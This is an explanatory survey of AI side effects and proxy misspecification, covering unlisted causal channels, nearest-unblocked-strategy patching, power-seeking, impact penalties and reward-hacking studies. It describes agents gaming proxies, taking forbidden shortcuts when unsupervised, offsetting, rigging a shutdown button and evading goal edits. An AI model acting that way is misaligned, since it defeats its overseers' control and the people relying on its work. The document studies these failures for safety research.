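A proxy that includes every attribute can still lead to a worse outcome than one that omits some. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that reward every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. The state with revenue at 10 and everything else at zero is efficient, meaning that nobody could raise one attribute without lowering another. The paper's theorem therefore implies that some proxy that values all four attributes is maximized at this state. The total there is only 10, which is worse than the 14.1 from a proxy that ignores two of the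 attributes.

Cross and colleagues obtain similar results for tests that compare an agent's values with people's values state by state. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent that agrees with people about the other three settings could still rank the crash highest. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and an error about one of them could be enough to cause the same failure. These results prove that some bad proxies pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues call one of their constructions "not particularly natural".

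How much would a designer have to specify to be safe? *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a lower bound for a capable agent that knows its environment and pursues a fixed objective based on outcomes. The number of bits of information about the designer's preferences must be at least

(1/p)·D,

where p is the highest attainability of any single outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. D measures the gap between a safe level of performance and the level that results from optimising an arbitrary objective. If those levels are 0.5 and 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, because the agent needs instructions for all the cases in which a given safe outcome turns out to be unattainable.

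This bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, though an extension allows for groups of similar outcomes. Extra actions that make outcomes easier to attain raise p, so greater reach can lower the bound if nothing else changes. The danger in this model comes mainly from the agent's knowledge of its environment, as it did for the coding agent on the energy grid.

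### Limiting impact and updating the objective

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the agent hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain for the person. If revenue and quality start at 1 and the other two attributes at 5, the agent can raise revenue and quality to 5 and reach the best total of 20. If the other two start at 7, all the resources are already in use and the agent can't improve anything. In practice, the remedy is hard to apply because the agent has to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, and the cut wall would be one of them.

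The other remedy is to update the objective as the world changes. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state and either supplies a new proxy or turns the agent off. This requires an *efficient* agent, one that lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only when doing so benefits the proxy. If the agent could destroy things for no gain, the person would have to turn it off at once. With an efficient agent, the person should build the proxy from the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning those that add the most utility per extra unit of resources. In the recommender example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). The person should therefore choose revenue and quality when they are at 1 and the others are at 7. Once all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the system.

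Improvement is guaranteed only close to the current state, so the agent must not change the world too fast for people to react. If the proxy is reliable within a distance of 2 and the agent moves 0.1 per minute, someone has to check every 20 minutes. An agent that moves 100 times as fast needs a check every 12 seconds. In theory, combining both remedies leads to the best possible state if the assumptions of each hold. Neth doubts that this would work in practice, because the person would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and people use proxies when they can't do that.

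Another option is to stop optimising early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, under mild conditions, optimising some proxy to a limited degree improves on the starting point, even if the designer can convey very little information. The third row of the recommender table shows such a point. But the proxy score rises smoothly past 10 to 14.1, so the designer can't tell from the score when to stop. Neth suggests watching for a general sense that things are getting worse. This is easier than measuring every attribute, but that sense may come too late if the damage goes unnoticed.

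### Reach without a motive

A robot with a cutting tool leaves most walls alone because they aren't in its way. An agent therefore doesn't necessarily do more harm as its reach grows. The method of Farquhar and colleagues depends on this difference between what an agent can affect and what it has a motive to affect.

The gap between fragile and robust parts of the environment may narrow as agents become more capable. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares) models a universe divided into regions, some of which the agent cares about. The agent can gather resources from any region to use in the ones it cares about. According to *New paper*, a 2015 summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, highly capable agents in this model nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are worth more than those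 used to extract them. Suppose a region contains metal worth 5 units of resources to the agent. If mining it uses 8 units, the agent leaves it alone. If a better machine reduces that to 3, the agent has a reason to mine it, even though its goals haven't changed.

Extra options can also be attractive in themselves. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, an action that keeps more options open is at least as likely to be optimal as one that keeps fewer open, under most ways of assigning rewards. If one door leads to one room and another to three, and each room is equally likely to hold the largest reward, the second door is the better choice three times out of four. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also models ignorance about an agent's goals by generating the goals at random. It counts something as a convergent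 goal if an agent with random goals is more likely than not to pursue it.

Designers don't pick goals at random, though, and an agent can keep many options open without damaging anything. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that misalignment can be slight. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but it doesn't follow that it would disempower humanity. It would do that only if it valued some achievable goal strongly enough to outweigh the harm. Similarly, when the cleaning robot has one floor to clean and a full battery, it gains nothing from the neighbours' copper pipes, however easily it could get them. The argument from resources is much stronger for an agent that can always use more resources to advance its objective.

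### Avoiding and repairing damage

A robot with an arm can knock a vase off a shelf or catch one that is falling. Let H(π) be the expected harm of a policy π compared with doing nothing. When an agent gains policies and keeps its old ones, the lowest H among them cannot rise and the highest cannot fall. Greater capability can therefore widen the range of possible harm in both directions, and the agent's objective determines where in that range it ends up.

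A more capable agent is safer for a component its objective covers, but the extra skill may go unused for one that nobody listed. A robot that cut a hole in a wall might be able to fill it, but its model doesn't include the hole and its reward doesn't depend on it. Repair also has physical limits, since an agent that can glue a vase together may be unable to revive a dead cat.

Rewarding repair in general is risky. In an Arbital example, an agent that is penalized for changing the world cures cancer, then kills other people to keep the annual death rate where it was. More capable agents have more ways to offset their own effects, including editing people's brains so they don't notice the changes. An agent that counts such offsets as repairs would do more damage by repairing than by leaving things alone.

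### Physical limits

An agent's reach cannot grow without limit, and the speed of light sets the firmest bound. No agent in London can affect how a coin lands in Tokyo a hundredth of a second from now, because light travels only about 3,000 kilometres in that time. An action can influence only what lies in what physicists call its future light cone. The past is outside that cone, and so are the laws of nature and the facts of arithmetic.

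These things are permanently robust, but that helps a designer little, because things like yesterday's weather don't need protecting from a cleaning robot. People usually want to protect things that depend on the past but can still change, such as the record of a patient's treatment, which is well within an agent's reach. The coin in Tokyo is safe for only a moment, and an agent may be able to affect coins that land there next week.

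Limits on energy seem more useful. A robot with a 100-watt motor delivers about 8.6 megajoules in a day, enough to melt some 26 kilograms of ice, so it can't melt much of a glacier with its motor alone. But the limit doesn't cover energy that the robot releases from other sources. A match supplies very little of the heat in a forest fire, and an agent that can send messages can set other people's machines to work using almost no energy of its own. An energy budget can therefore justify labelling a component robust only if the agent can't affect it by triggering something larger, and only while the budget stays fixed.

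No new tool can make an "acceptable" label wrong if the household doesn't mind any change the agent might ever make to the component. But that has to include changes the household has never pictured, such as burning the garden's dead twigs next to the shed. None of these limits makes a component permanently robust if people care about it and the agent might one day affect it.

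## Formal analysis of effects that travel through unlisted channels

The robot with the cutting tool damaged a wall that nobody had listed as protected. An agent can also obey the list and still harm a listed component, because the designer doesn't know every way the agent can affect it. An *unlisted channel* is a causal route, missing from the designer's model or list, through which an agent can affect a protected component.

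This kind of harm can happen in three ways, each requiring a different motive.

| How the harm happens | Example | Motive the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a causal link | Heating one room dries the air in the next | None involving the protected component |
| A permitted component carries the same information as the protected one | A player's skill with a weapon changes together with the player's opinion of it | A motive to change the permitted component |
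| The agent searches for the nearest plan the list doesn't block | A hurried robot that may not break white vases breaks a blue one | A motive to get what the blocked plan would have achieved |

### A link missing from the model

Suppose an agent controls the heating in a building that contains an archive of old paper. The designer forbids the agent to change the archive's humidity but lets it change the temperature of the storeroom next door. The designer's model includes no link between the two, but in reality the archive's humidity changes by 0.2 percentage points for every degree of change in the storeroom. The paper starts to deteriorate once the humidity has changed by 3 points.

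| Largest temperature change the agent can make | Humidity change in the model | Real humidity change | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 0 | 1 point | No |
| 20 degrees | 0 | 4 points | Yes |

The safety proof is identical for both agents. No action in this model changes the humidity, so every heating policy satisfies the linear program of Zhang and colleagues. The proof does not depend on how far the agent can move the temperature, although the damage begins at 3/0.2 = 15 degrees. The guarantee was strictly false even for the weaker agent, which also changed a locked feature, but by too little to matter.

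Tests of the weaker agent might have revealed the link. Suppose the archive's humidity varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 1-point change on a single day would be indistinguishable from that variation. But if a tester compared 32 days of extra heating with 32 ordinary days, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of 2·√(1/32 + 1/32) = 0.5 points, so the test would probably detect the effect. The tester could then predict a 4-point change at 20 degrees, but only because the effect is proportional to the amount of heating. If the link were a vent that opened after 10 degrees of heating, tests at 5 degrees would find no effect.

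Small effects through separate channels can also add up. Heating the storeroom might move the humidity by 1 point, opening a corridor door by 1.5 and running a fan by 1. Each action is harmless alone, but together they move the humidity by 3.5 points and damage the paper.

Removing the agent's motive to change the humidity doesn't save the paper, because the agent might still heat the storeroom for someone working there. The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues would still help. Suppose the agent also pays for the archive's dehumidifier, so drier air saves it money. If the designer calculates this saving from default humidity values, the agent gains nothing by drying the archive, even through a link nobody has drawn. However, a designer who doesn't know about the link might take the default values from readings the heating has already altered, which would restore the motive.

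*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives a test for side effects that would catch the problem if the designer had the right diagram. The test looks for impact incentives, which cover influence with or without a motive. A diagram allows an impact incentive on a component if one path leads from the decision to the component and another, which need not pass through the component, leads from the decision to a reward. Heating affects both the humidity and the worker's comfort, so the true diagram allows an impact incentive on humidity, but the designer's diagram misses it because it lacks the path to humidity. Even the true diagram doesn't distinguish 5 degrees from 20.

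An agent that learns its own model may discover an unlisted channel before the designer does. Carey defines intention using the model that matches the agent's beliefs, which may differ from reality. A designer who looks for intentions in their own diagram could therefore miss a plan based on the agent's more accurate model.

### The sword and the mace

Armstrong and Gorman's counterexample to removing motives is set in a mobile game. An agent chooses opponents for new players and earns reward when the new players buy weapons. It can match a new player with a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides the weapon made the difference, and buys one. To prevent this manipulation, the designer treats the player's ranking of the weapons as fragile. The agent now earns reward for the purchase it would predict if the ranking had stayed the same.

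This works if the choice is between a plain longsword that costs 5 coins and a much flashier sword that costs 20 but is no better in combat. The player learns to use a sword from either opponent, so only the ranking differs between the two matches. When the agent assumes the original ranking, it predicts a 5-coin purchase in both cases and has no reason to choose the flashy opponent.

Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. A player who loses to a mace overrates maces afterward and also starts learning to use one.

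| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player gains | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Weapons are equal | Longsword, 5 coins |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace, 20 coins |
| Mace | Mace | Weapons are equal | Never observed |

The agent has to predict the purchase in the last row, but no player is ever in that situation. Two rules fit everything it has seen, and more data of the same kind won't help it choose between them. The missing entry is 5 coins if purchases follow the ranking and 20 if they follow skill. An agent that has learned the second rule keeps choosing the opponent with the mace and distorting players' rankings, just as it would if the designer had protected nothing.

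The cause is *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For skill K and ranking R, it is

I(K; R) = Σ P(k, r)·log₂[P(k, r) / (P(k)·P(r))], summed over all pairs of values.

If the agent chooses each opponent half the time, the mace version has 1 bit of mutual information, because a player's skill determines the ranking. The version with two swords has 0 bits, because the skill never varies.

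In practice, a few players might lose to the mace without changing their ranking, which would give the agent some data for the last row. Armstrong and Gorman doubt these players would be typical. One might be an artist who doesn't notice how strong the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. If 90% of these rare players were such artists and the rest bought the longsword, the agent would predict an average purchase of 0.9·20 + 0.1·5 = 18.5 coins and choose the mace for everyone because of a few artists.

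None of this contradicts Proposition 1, which assumes that the agent maximises a correctly calculated score. The agent here miscalculates its score, unless purchases do follow skill. In that case, the distorted ranking is a side effect of teaching people to use maces.

There may be ways to fill in the missing row. Carey cites work showing that, under certain assumptions, a system can infer people's hidden preferences from gradual changes in their behaviour over long periods. This might separate ranking from skill if the two change at different speeds. Armstrong and Gorman prefer to base the counterfactual on a random future event that has no mutual information with the agent's present decisions, because those decisions can't affect it. This rules out the player's ranking, which the agent affects by choosing the opponent.

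### Replies to the counterexample

Tom Everitt, who helped develop the concept of a control incentive, agreed that an agent without one can still influence a component as a side effect, especially if the component and the reward are statistically dependent. He and his colleagues had already renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to mark the difference. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater than this suggested, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the component.

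Koen Holtman, who works on similar agent designs, objected to how Armstrong and Gorman drew the diagram. They show the choice of opponent affecting purchases only through the player's ranking and knowledge of the game. Leaving out a direct arrow implies that no other channel exists, which Holtman thought was clearly false. The agent could match players with someone who was certain to win and steal everything they owned. The players would then have to buy replacements, whatever they thought of the weapons.

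Holtman proposes restoring the arrow, then splitting further channels off from it and treating each one like the ranking. Adding knowledge to the protected components would fix the mace example, because the agent would then assume the player's original skill as well as the original ranking. But each addition also makes the agent less able to increase purchases. With knowledge protected, for instance, it would no longer gain anything by teaching people the game. Holtman points out that if the designer wants to go that far, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

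Another commenter suggested that the method would work if an arrow led directly from the decision to the reward. Holtman answered that a designer can always collapse a chain of arrows into one, or expand one into a chain, without changing the predictions. A single arrow may therefore represent any number of unlisted channels.

Holtman still sees value in the method when the designer knows the channel. Suppose a website suggests five posts in a row, and a reader who doesn't click the next link leaves. Each cat post has a 50% chance of a click. The first panda post has a 40% chance, but a reader who clicks it becomes so fond of pandas that they are certain to click the other four. Five panda posts get 0.4·5 = 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts get about 0.97. An agent that ignores the change in taste gives every panda post a 40% chance, so it predicts about 0.66 clicks for pandas and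 shows cats. But if every available post changed people's opinions, the agent would change them whichever posts it chose.

### Correlations that the agent creates or stores

In the mace example, the correlation comes from the game. An agent may also have a reason to create a correlation itself. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes an alternative to Taylor's method for ignoring a channel. If B is the channel, such as whether anyone presses a shutdown button, an action a gets the score

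Σ P(b)·E[U | a, b], summed over all values b.

A comment posted three years later describes how the agent could still raise its score by interfering with the button, even though the probabilities P(b) don't depend on its action. Suppose P(b) gives a 50% chance that someone presses the button, and a press would leave the agent with nothing. Ordinary work is worth 10 if nobody presses it, so it scores 0.5·10 = 5. The agent could instead buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000, and arrange for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. If nobody presses the button, the ticket must have won, so this plan scores 0.5·1,000 = 500, although its real expected value is 0.001 and it almost guarantees a shutdown.

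The loophole exists because the formula *conditions* on the button, treating its state as evidence about the lottery. A path-specific score instead *sets* the button to a default value, which leaves the ticket's chance of winning at one in a million. In practice, an agent may have to estimate the effect of setting a variable from cases where the variable happened to have that value, which could reintroduce the same loophole.

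A correlation can also be stored in what an agent has learned. Carey describes a system trained by Q-learning, which estimates the reward that follows from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole system as the agent, a path runs from its action through the later state of the environment to the reward, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the diagram of the same system treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the effect on the environment becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears.

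For example, the recommender with the 80% and 40% click rates might learn a table containing 0.8 for political posts and 0.4 for apolitical ones, because earlier users became polarised and clicked more. Picking the larger number involves no causal path through anyone's opinions, yet the system still polarises each new user, and its choice is closely fitted to the reward that polarisation brings. Carey concludes that tests for a motive are sensitive to such modelling choices and that more research is needed to reduce this sensitivity.

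### The nearest plan that the list does not block

When an agent does something harmful, its designers will usually forbid it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this may achieve little. The agent chose the harmful plan because it scored well, so similar plans probably score well too. After the designers penalise the harmful plan, the new best plan may be the most similar one that escapes the penalty.

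In the entry's example, an agent's goal is to make people happy. At first it organises files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, and its programmers add one penalty after another.

| What the programmers penalise | The agent's next plan |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Give them cocaine |
| Giving them any drug on the prohibited list | Invent a new drug |
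| Forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Build a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Letting any machine force heroin on people | Pay humans to do it |
| Having anyone drug people without consent | Run advertisements for heroin |
| Persuading people to take drugs | Alter their brains to produce natural opiates |

After the last penalty, the agent goes back to useful chores and seems safe. It thinks of altering brains only later, when it is capable enough to stop the programmers from editing its goals.

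How well a list prevents harm depends heavily on how the agent searches. Suppose an agent has 100,000 possible plans, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a list blocks 990 (99%) of the harmful ones. An agent that picks one of the remaining plans at random has about one chance in 10,000 of choosing a harmful one. But if harmful plans score higher than harmless ones, an agent that finds the best remaining plan will always choose a harmful one.

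Arbital gives three conditions for the problem. The agent's search must be able to find a substitute for a blocked plan. The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the nearby plans. And the agent must lack an exact definition of what people want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square works in almost the same way. Chess is far richer but fails the third, because a program can be given an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching a definition of good play.

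It matters whether the designer of a split forbids a method or an outcome. Locking a vase forbids the outcome, which rules out new ways of breaking it, but the robot may still find another component that serves the same purpose. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a robot rushing through its work breaks a white vase. After its designers forbid breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and they then add rules for red, mauve-turquoise and black vases.

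The post suggests that the robot should treat these patches as examples and learn the general rule behind them. From patches about vases, cats and paintings, it might even infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. One commenter is optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of vase colours. The reply is that the simplest rule may be the wrong one. If people reward an agent by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that the button produces them. Another commenter doubts that a capable AI would need such narrow patches, since a child whose grandfather shouts about a broken white vase doesn't conclude that it's fine to break blue ones.

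That objection works well for vases, but less well where the general rule is complicated. Arbital gives the example of "poisonous", which is a single word to a person but covers a set of molecules with a very irregular boundary. A list of examples is unlikely to trace all of it. The entry argues that human values are similar. It also notes that people often respond to a new law with behaviour that only just complies. A comment on the vase post gives a software example, in which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko several times found nearby strategies after the rules of a naval wargame changed.

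Impact penalties can have the same weakness. Arbital describes an agent that measures its impact by comparing what happens with what would have happened if it had done nothing. If the agent first builds a backup agent that would do the same job in its place, doing nothing leads to almost the same result. Each agent then calculates that its own impact is close to zero, even if their combined impact is enormous.

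Critics can reasonably argue that the problem affects one kind of design rather than every capable agent. In the discussion below the Arbital entry, one commenter thinks sensible designers would never build an agent that maximises a crude goal minus a list of penalties, because that approach is obviously hopeless. The respondent predicts that alternatives, such as agents trained to act in ways people approve of, will also end up searching a rich space for the highest score. If so, the problem depends more on how hard the agent searches than on how designers write the goal.

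### Finding the causal graph

With a complete causal graph, the designer would not be surprised by the effect in the archive, but would still need to know the strength of each link. Even ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different graphs without loops, so researchers search for the right one with *causal discovery* algorithms, which infer the arrows from data.

Many of these algorithms assume *causal sufficiency*, meaning that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) shows that if a hidden variable affects both Y and Z, an algorithm that assumes sufficiency connects Y and Z directly. In the archive, an unmeasured boiler might warm the storeroom and dry the archive through separate pipes. The algorithm would then link the two rooms, even if heating the storeroom by other means did nothing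 to the archive. This false link would restrict the agent unnecessarily, but missing a real link could lead the agent to destroy the archive's paper.

The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm allows for hidden common causes. It marks the end of a connection with a circle when the data don't determine the direction. A cautious designer could treat every undetermined connection as a possible route to a fragile component. However, *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) explains that FCI mainly describes relations among observed variables and generally doesn't identify the hidden variables or the links between them.

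Other methods do look for hidden variables, but they need assumptions about how those variables are connected. According to *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (2026), three decades of work have not produced a general method without such assumptions because researchers have lacked a general account of which graphs would produce the same data. Until they know which differences between graphs the data can reveal, they generally can't design a method to find them.

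Experiments provide better evidence than observation alone. Someone who randomly varies the storeroom temperature and measures the humidity can learn whether temperature affects humidity. But *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) shows that even experiments on individual variables may not identify the whole graph. An arrow found this way represents a real effect, but the effect may pass through something hidden. The heat might dry the archive through the wall, or a caretaker might open a window whenever the storeroom gets too warm. If the caretaker is responsible, the link could vanish when someone else takes the job.

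Experiments also take time. If each free component needs 64 days of testing, as the storeroom did, testing 20 of them one after another takes 1,280 days, or about three and a half years. If their effects add up, varying all 20 at random during the same 64 days is a much faster alternative. But some effects appear only when components are in particular combinations, and 64 days would cover very few of those combinations.

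Designers can sometimes start from expert knowledge because, as Carey points out, experts may know which variables affect each other without knowing by how much. Carey and colleagues also cite an argument that nobody can infer incentives without making some assumptions. Carey notes that people who watch an agent and adapt to its policy can create routes of influence that the original graph doesn't show. For example, a caretaker who learns that the agent heats the storeroom every Monday might start leaving the archive door open on Mondays.

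Nobody can observe the effects of a tool before it is used, or of 20 degrees of heating in a building whose temperature has never varied by more than 5. The direct test is to heat the storeroom by 20 degrees and see what happens to the archive, preferably with blank sheets in place of the old paper.

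## Simulation experiments with a given split and with none

A split is easy to test in simulation, because researchers can damage any part of the environment and start again. They can run the same agent hundreds of times, or make it more capable while keeping its reward fixed. They can also remove the designer's list of fragile and robust parts and see how well the agent does without it.

### A recommender with no motive to change tastes

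Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objective on a simulated news service that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built for an earlier study. The service has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step the recommender receives a sample of users, chooses a type of article for each one and earns a reward of 1 for every click. Users are more likely to click on topics they like more. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often in later samples. Users also become slightly more interested in topics they have just seen. The split treats users' preferences as fragile and their loyalty as robust.

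Each run trains a population of small neural networks for 2,000 steps. The networks learn from individual clicks, and every 10 steps copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst. This replacement creates an incentive to change users' tastes, because a network whose users have become more predictable gets more clicks and is more likely to survive. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recalculated the score that decides which networks survive, using default preferences in place of the real ones and trying each of their three baselines. For the policy baseline, they used the preferences that users would have developed if the recommender had chosen articles at random.

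Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The recommenders were about as accurate as with ordinary training. Loyalty also changed about as fast, as expected, since nobody had tried to protect it.

Preferences still drifted, even when the recommender chose every article at random. A random recommender has no incentive to change preferences, so preferences in this simulation are unstable, and removing that incentive can't stop the drift.

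A simplified version with two topics shows why an accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one. Suppose a user's interest starts at 0.6 for politics and 0.8 for sport. A random recommender shows both topics equally and adds 0.5 to each, giving 1.1 and 1.3. An accurate one shows only sport and adds 1 to it, giving 0.6 and 1.8. Farquhar and colleagues measure drift by cosine distance, which compares the proportions in two lists of numbers. That distance is about 0.002 for the random recommender and 0.051 for the accurate one, roughly 30 times as much.

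So a recommender may change people's tastes faster simply because it has become better at its job. An older remedy, which keeps moving recommenders between separate groups of users, had this problem. At first it slowed both learning and drift, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted further.

Users in this simulation grow fonder of what they see because the programmers made them do so, so the experiment is no evidence about how easily real readers change their minds. It is still good evidence about what happens to the guarantee when a component is unstable.

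### The same reward and a more capable agent

Pan and colleagues varied the capability of agents in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them and scored the agents on the true reward. These environments have no explicit split, but an agent is free to change anything its proxy leaves out, just as it is free to change a robust component.

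They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they increased by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Was there an abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
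| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for illness too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood sugar | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In the clearest abrupt shift, the agent controls cares joining a busy road from a slip road, and its proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller networks merge their cars, which slows the other traffic a little. Larger ones stop their cars on the slip road and never merge, which raises the average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the main road and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 18 metres per second. If it stops, the others travel at 20, and the average across all 20 cars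 is 19. But the average journey over 3,600 metres takes 200 seconds if the car merges and 360 seconds if it waits an hour before driving the same distance.

Pan and colleagues call such a shift a *phase transition*, a threshold of capability at which the agent adopts a different kind of policy and the true reward drops sharply. In tests, networks below the threshold would merge politely. The larger networks had the same controls, so they could affect no more of the environment, but they found a policy that the smaller ones missed.

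The epidemic simulator comes closest to a split with a missing component. The agent tightens or relaxes social distancing, and its proxy covers health and the economy but not political cost. Agents with larger networks impose restrictions earlier, before the public sees signs of infection. This keeps intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but people may resent rules they see no reason for.

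Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In the traffic simulator, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. This experiment did extend the agent's reach, because finer steps make new policies available. In the epidemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information and slightly lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did no harm but longer training did, so a designer who checked only network size would have thought the proxy was safe.

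Four of the nine proxies caused no harm as networks grew, so capability alone doesn't determine whether a proxy causes harm. The blood sugar result also depends on whose values define the true reward. Larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of a dangerous episode, which many patients would call an improvement. Pan and colleagues scored it as a loss because their imagined patient is short of money. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented would have.

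A designer might not notice an abrupt shift in time. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the epidemic task, where guessing would score 50%. Watching the proxy wouldn't have helped much either, because in most cases it was positively correlated with the true reward, even for agents that exploited it.

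### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

These simulators used small, specialised networks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies language models and raises the pressure on a proxy without changing the model. The model writes several answers and a learned proxy picks one, so the researchers raise the pressure by increasing the number of answers. As they do, the true reward often rises to a peak and then falls. In some cases it falls from the start, and in others it falls or stays flat before rising suddenly when the number of answers is large. A designer who extrapolates from a few measurements could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

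Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small safety tests, into text. They trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a visible reward and measured safety with a hidden one. In a boat race, every size of model learned to shuffle back and forth over one square that gives a reward. The two largest earned about 22 visible points and almost no hidden ones, although finishing laps would have earned about 50. In another test, an agent can take a forbidden short cut when its supervisor is away. The hidden score there rose with model size, from about 10 in the better runs at 7 billion parameters to about 25 at 14 billion, but the visible score stayed about 15 points above it. Before this training, the models showed no such gap.

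*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found something closer to the opposite of the traffic result. It gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results. One likely reason is that the specification describes what the hidden tests check, whereas the traffic agent had no description of what its designers really wanted. Weak agents can also fail the hidden tests without gaming the visible ones, so part of the gap may reflect a lack of skill. Stronger models still had some gap, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

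A model can also be able to exploit a proxy without doing so. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures how well a language model understands what a flawed evaluator will accept. In its test environment, visible exploitation appeared only above a certain model size, together with this understanding. But the model that understood the evaluator best, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, exploited it less often than other models with similar training. The lower rate seems to come from safety training, so a designer would be wrong to interpret it as inability.

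One proposed remedy, from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), is to train against a set of plausible proxy rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. This protects against more mistakes than training against a single proxy, but someone still has to judge how strong the correlation is.

### Penalising lost possibilities

Krakovna and colleagues give the agent no list of fragile components. It loses reward for making parts of its environment unreachable. At each step it receives

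r(s, a) − β·d(s; s′),

where r(s, a) is the task reward, s in the penalty is the state after the action, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The measure d is *relative reachability*,

d(s; s′) = (1/N)·Σ max[R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0], summed over all N states y.

In the simplest version, R(s; y) is 1 if the agent can get from s to y and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. A discounted version also penalizes the agent for states that now take longer to reach.

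A simple example is a household described by a vase, a twig and the bolt on the bathroom door, each with two possible values, which gives eight states. Breaking the vase puts four of them permanently out of reach, so d is 0.5, and nobody had to mark the vase as fragile. But snapping the twig also gives 0.5, and bolting the door gives zero, even if a resident is inside, because the robot can unbolt it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people's feedback. This would bring back the designer's judgement about what matters, but in degrees instead of two classes.

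An older penalty measures only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. In one test, a robot has to move a box out of its way, either by pushing it sideways or by taking a shorter route that wedges it in a corner. The robot can't exactly restore the starting position after either push, so the older penalty was the same for both and the robot wedged the box. With relative reachability, it pushed the box sideways, because a box in a corner makes more states unreachable.

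The baseline affected the results as much as the measure did. Krakovna and colleagues reused the conveyor belt that carries sushi to a customer and added a belt that carries a vase towards destruction. The agent earns 50 points for lifting the vase off that belt. The table gives results for the discounted version of relative reachability.

| Baseline state | Leaves the sushi for the customer | Leaves the rescued vase off the belt |
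|---|---|---|
| The starting state | No | Yes |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | Yes | No |
| What would have happened if the agent had skipped its last action | Yes | Yes |

The failure in the second row is called *offsetting*. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. The agent collects its 50 points, then puts the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to that baseline.

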